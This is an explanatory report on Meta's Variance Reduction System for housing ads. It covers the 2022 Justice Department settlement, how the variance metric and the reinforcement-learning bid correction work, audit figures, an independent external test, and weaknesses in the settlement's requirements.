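Advertisers choose a target audience, but Meta's algorithms decide which members of that audience see the ad. Early criticism concerned targeting, as when ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Ali, Sapiezynski and others then ran pairs of ads with neutral targeting and found that the paired ads still reached audiences that differed by sex and race. Later audits found skewed delivery of ads for jobs and education. Neutral targeting doesn't prevent this because the algorithms favour users who seem likely to click.

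The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019. The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and settled the same day. It called the suit its first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, which the Justice Department describes as the maximum penalty available at the time.

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) covers ads for renting or buying a home and for related services such as mortgages and home insurance. The lawsuit concerned seven protected characteristics, including religion and disability, but VRS corrects only for sex and estimated race or ethnicity. Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend VRS to employment and credit ads, which the settlement did not require.

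Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after the judge approved the agreement. Unless the parties extended the term, the agreement no longer requires Meta to run VRS or report its results, and the court can no longer enforce it. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations also lasted only for the term. Its permanent release covers claims that existed in June 2022, so in principle it could bring a new case over later conduct. The political climate may make that unlikely. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* calls 2025 a year of "Institutional Adoption and Deregulation" for AI in housing. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running at the same strength since the term ended.

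### What the system measures

An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta weights these people by how many ads they saw. For a group *g*,

eligible ratio(*g*) = impressions of all ads to eligible members of *g* / impressions of all ads to the eligible audience

delivery ratio(*g*) = impressions of this ad to members of *g* / all impressions of this ad

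Suppose 500 men and 500 women are eligible to see an ad, and in the past month each man saw 100 ads and each woman 150. Women's eligible ratio is 60 per cent. If the ad's delivery matches that ratio exactly, the average woman sees it 1.5 times as often as the average man. The target is therefore exposure in proportion to platform use, so exposure per person is equal only if both groups use the platform equally.

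The variance of an ad, which has nothing to do with variance in statistics, is

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio(*g*) − delivery ratio(*g*)|

where the sum runs over all groups. It equals the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to produce a perfect match. If the eligible ratios are 50 and 50 per cent and the ad goes 58 per cent to women and 42 per cent to men, the variance is ½ × (8 + 8) = 8 per cent. The ad passes the settlement's 10 per cent threshold and fails its 5 per cent one.

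The measure protects small groups poorly because it uses percentage points. A group with 10 per cent of eligible impressions could receive none of an ad's impressions, and the variance would be 10 per cent, which still passes.

Meta takes sex from users' profiles. It doesn't store users' race, so it estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with the racial make-up of a person's local area. Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 per cent are white. If Black people have double their national share in the person's area and white people have half of theirs, the odds that the person is Black rather than white are 0.4 × 2 to 0.6 × 0.5, which gives a 73 per cent chance that the person is Black. Meta counts a person in a group if the chance is at least 50 per cent. It also adds random noise to the totals so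 that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them.

### How the correction works

Each time Meta has room for an ad, it holds an auction. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), a team at Meta, explain in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* how VRS intervenes:

total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality

The advertiser's bid here is the value of one impression, which depends on the user's estimated chance of responding. If an advertiser would pay 200 cents for a click and the user has an estimated 2 per cent chance of clicking, the bid is 4 cents. With 1 cent added for quality, the ad's total is 5 cents, and it loses to a rival with a total of 6. Multiplying the bid by 1.5 raises the ad's total to 7 cents, so it wins.

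A controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, decides when to apply the multiplier. Its inputs are the direction of the ad's current gap for each group and a user embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the person's activity. It doesn't receive the user's sex or race. A separate model, trained on ad clicks, produces the embeddings without using any data that directly state sex or race or are derived from them.

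The controller learns from batches of impressions in a simulator built from past auctions. If women have been underexposed and a batch goes to 60 women and 40 men, the reward is 60 − 40 = 20, apart from the added noise. The controller receives only this total, not the contribution of each impression, but over many batches it can learn which embeddings tend to raise the reward. To do this well, it must in effect recognise patterns of activity that are more common among women or among Black users, even though the privacy rule restricts the data it receives.

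The system has separate controllers for sex and race, and it boosts an ad only if both signal a boost. Meta fixed the boost at a size that would lift an ad to the top of the auction about 40 per cent of the time. A second version of the system also lowers bids for users in groups that are ahead. FairCo's boost instead grows with the accumulated gap. A fixed boost is simpler, but it may never close the gap if rivals bid far more for the group that is behind.

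Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions for two weeks on Meta's live ad system. The table shows how much each one reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10 per cent.

| Version | Sex, simulation | Sex, live test | Estimated race, simulation | Estimated race, live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

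The live results were worse than the simulated ones in every case, partly because the simulator did not fully reproduce real auctions. The improvement took about two weeks to level off.

### Meeting the settlement's targets

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department approved the choice. The figures below are for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and come from the June and October 2024 editions of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*.

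| Group and threshold | Required coverage | January to April 2024 | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. Among these ads, 6.3 per cent missed the 10 per cent threshold for sex between May and August, and 16.2 per cent missed it for race. If VRS was still as effective as the better version in the live test, about 27 per cent would have missed it for sex and about 35 per cent for race without the system. These estimates are rough because the ads and the system may have changed since the test.

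Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but this mainly confirms the arithmetic, because both applied the same formula to totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse found that early in 2024 Meta left out some ads that carried a second label, such as credit, and that a software fault made some samples of the eligible audience too small. In October it noted that coverage for race depends on the cut-off used in BISG. It judged that none of these problems affected Meta's compliance.

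### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without access to Meta's data. They ran each ad twice, once with the housing label, which switches VRS on, and once without it. Since real housing ads must carry the label, they used six non-housing ads: two for education and one each for a hair product, golf, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and the average was about 1,500 impressions.

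The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta tells advertisers the region but not the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers included only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. With three audiences for each ad, and separate tests for race and sex, they had 36 pairs.

For race, the variance was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs without VRS, but below 10 per cent in all 18 with it, and below 5 per cent in 15 of those. For sex there was little to correct, since 15 of the 18 ads had a variance below 5 per cent without VRS.

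As outsiders, Imana and colleagues had to estimate the eligible ratio, and they used the average delivery ratio of the ads with VRS. This is partly circular, because any set of ads will be fairly close to its own average. The result is more convincing because the estimate, 42 per cent Black and 45 per cent male, was close to the make-up of the accounts that Meta matched to the voter records, which were about 43 per cent Black and 45 per cent male.

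Meta's correction had much less effect when it was extended to employment and credit ads. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43 to 44 per cent of its impressions went to Black users. With an employment or credit label, the share was 55 to 60 per cent, not far below the 60 to 65 per cent without any label. This test used a single ad and three audiences, but the difference between the housing label and the other two is large. The settlement set no coverage targets for employment and credit ads.

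#### Fewer people for the same money

With VRS, ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. In four of the six tests with the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. Researchers call this levelling down, which means the gap narrows because the better-served group loses and the other gains nothing.

These costs are less certain than the fall in variance. To keep the two versions of an ad from bidding against each other, the test showed them to different random audiences, so they may have faced different competition. The housing label could also affect delivery in ways unrelated to VRS. Since VRS took a few hours to start working, a one-day test might not show its effect on a longer campaign.

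Imana and colleagues then compared VRS with a simpler approach, splitting the $20 equally between four separate campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex. In the vast majority of comparisons, the split reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options based on race or sex. Meta could split the budget itself, as Imana and colleagues suggest, but it would then have to sort individual users by estimated race, which the current design avoids.

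### Gaps in the requirements

The settlement counts impressions rather than the number of different people who see an ad. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible ratios are equal, the ad's variance is zero. They recommend measuring how many different people in each group see an ad.

Coverage also gives every ad the same weight, regardless of how many impressions it receives. The 81 per cent target for race lets Meta miss the threshold on any 19 per cent of ads. In the researchers' sample of about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total, the largest 19 per cent of ads accounted for 79 per cent of impressions. Impressions may be less concentrated among housing ads, and there is no evidence that Meta neglects the large ones, but it could do so and still comply.

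Variance also does not distinguish between giving a group too many impressions and too few, so small shortfalls for one group can add up across ads. Suppose a group has 20 per cent of the eligible impressions for every ad, and all ads are the same size. If 61 per cent of ads give the group 15 per cent of their impressions, another 20 per cent give it 10 per cent and the rest give it nothing, Meta meets both targets for race. But the group gets only about 11 per cent of all impressions. This is close to the worst case, and in practice errors in opposite directions may partly cancel out. Limiting each group's total shortfall across all housing ads would prevent such a large gap.

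### How advertisers respond

Advertisers choose their budgets and bids, so a rule's effect depends on how they adapt to it. A rule that made an advertiser bid the same amount for both groups could create a gap between them where there was none, even though it sounds fair.

Suppose an advertiser could show an ad to 100 women and 100 men. The highest rival bid is spread evenly between 0 and 12 cents for women and between 0 and 8 cents for men, and the winner pays the highest rival bid. An advertiser who bids 6 cents for women and 4 cents for men wins half the auctions for each group and spends $2.50. If a rule requires equal bids, the same budget allows a bid of about 4.9 cents for everyone. The ad then reaches 41 women and 61 men, because rivals bid more for women.

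An equal-exposure rule removes the gap. The platform can multiply the bid of 4.9 cents by 1.22 for women and 0.82 for men, which restores the original bids and reaches 50 people in each group. VRS changes bids in the same way. The total falls by only 2 per cent, from 102 people to 100. The loss would be larger if rival bids differed more between the groups, but the example supports Imana and colleagues' view that parity doesn't have to be as expensive as it was in their test.

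Higher costs may also make advertisers spend less. If reaching each person costs 12 per cent more and an advertiser cuts the budget by 10 per cent, the ad reaches about 20 per cent fewer people. Both groups can lose equally, so the variance wouldn't reveal the loss. Imana and colleagues cite work by Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, who found that fairness constraints can discourage advertisers from taking part, and simulations by Baumann and others, in which levelling down occurred unless the platform explicitly shared the cost. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta bear part of the cost or require VRS not to reduce an ad's total impressions.

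Advertisers could also leave off the housing label, since unlabelled ads reached more people for the same money. Meta screens ads to prevent this, and the settlement required it to report how many housing ads its screening missed.

### A target that follows the audience

VRS shows that a platform can keep exposure close to a target for most ads, even as rivals' bids and the people online change. In the terms used for the four targets, this is average fair exposure within bounds. The variance covers all of an ad's impressions so far, so an ad can go mostly to women one day and mostly to men the next and still pass.

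The target depends on demand. Suppose 500 men and 500 women each see 100 ads a month, and the men then halve their use of the platform. Their eligible ratio drops from 50 to 33 per cent within a month, and VRS treats an ad that gives men a third of its impressions as balanced. If the men lost interest because of poor service, VRS would lower its target for men and do nothing to reverse the decline. The target is reasonable for judging one ad, since a landlord can't reach people who aren't online, but it can't keep exposure equal between two groups when exposure affects participation.

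The training method also leaves out feedback from users. Timmaraju and colleagues assume that raising or lowering a bid has no effect on a user's later embedding. This assumption makes the learning problem much easier but is unlikely to be strictly true, because Meta recalculates the embeddings every day from people's activity, and someone who sees more housing ads has more chances to click on them.

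Such feedback could help or hinder the correction. If members of an under-served group click on the extra ads, their estimated chance of clicking rises and the ads need less of a boost, much as the music recommender began to suggest more women by itself. If they ignore the ads, the estimate falls. In the auction example, if the estimate fell from 2 to 1 per cent, the total bid after applying the multiplier would drop from 7 cents to 4, and the ad would again lose to the rival's 6 cents.

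Meta's live test doesn't show which of these happens. It lasted two weeks and assigned segments of ads, not users, to the different versions, so there was no comparison group of users whose later clicks or time on the platform could be measured.
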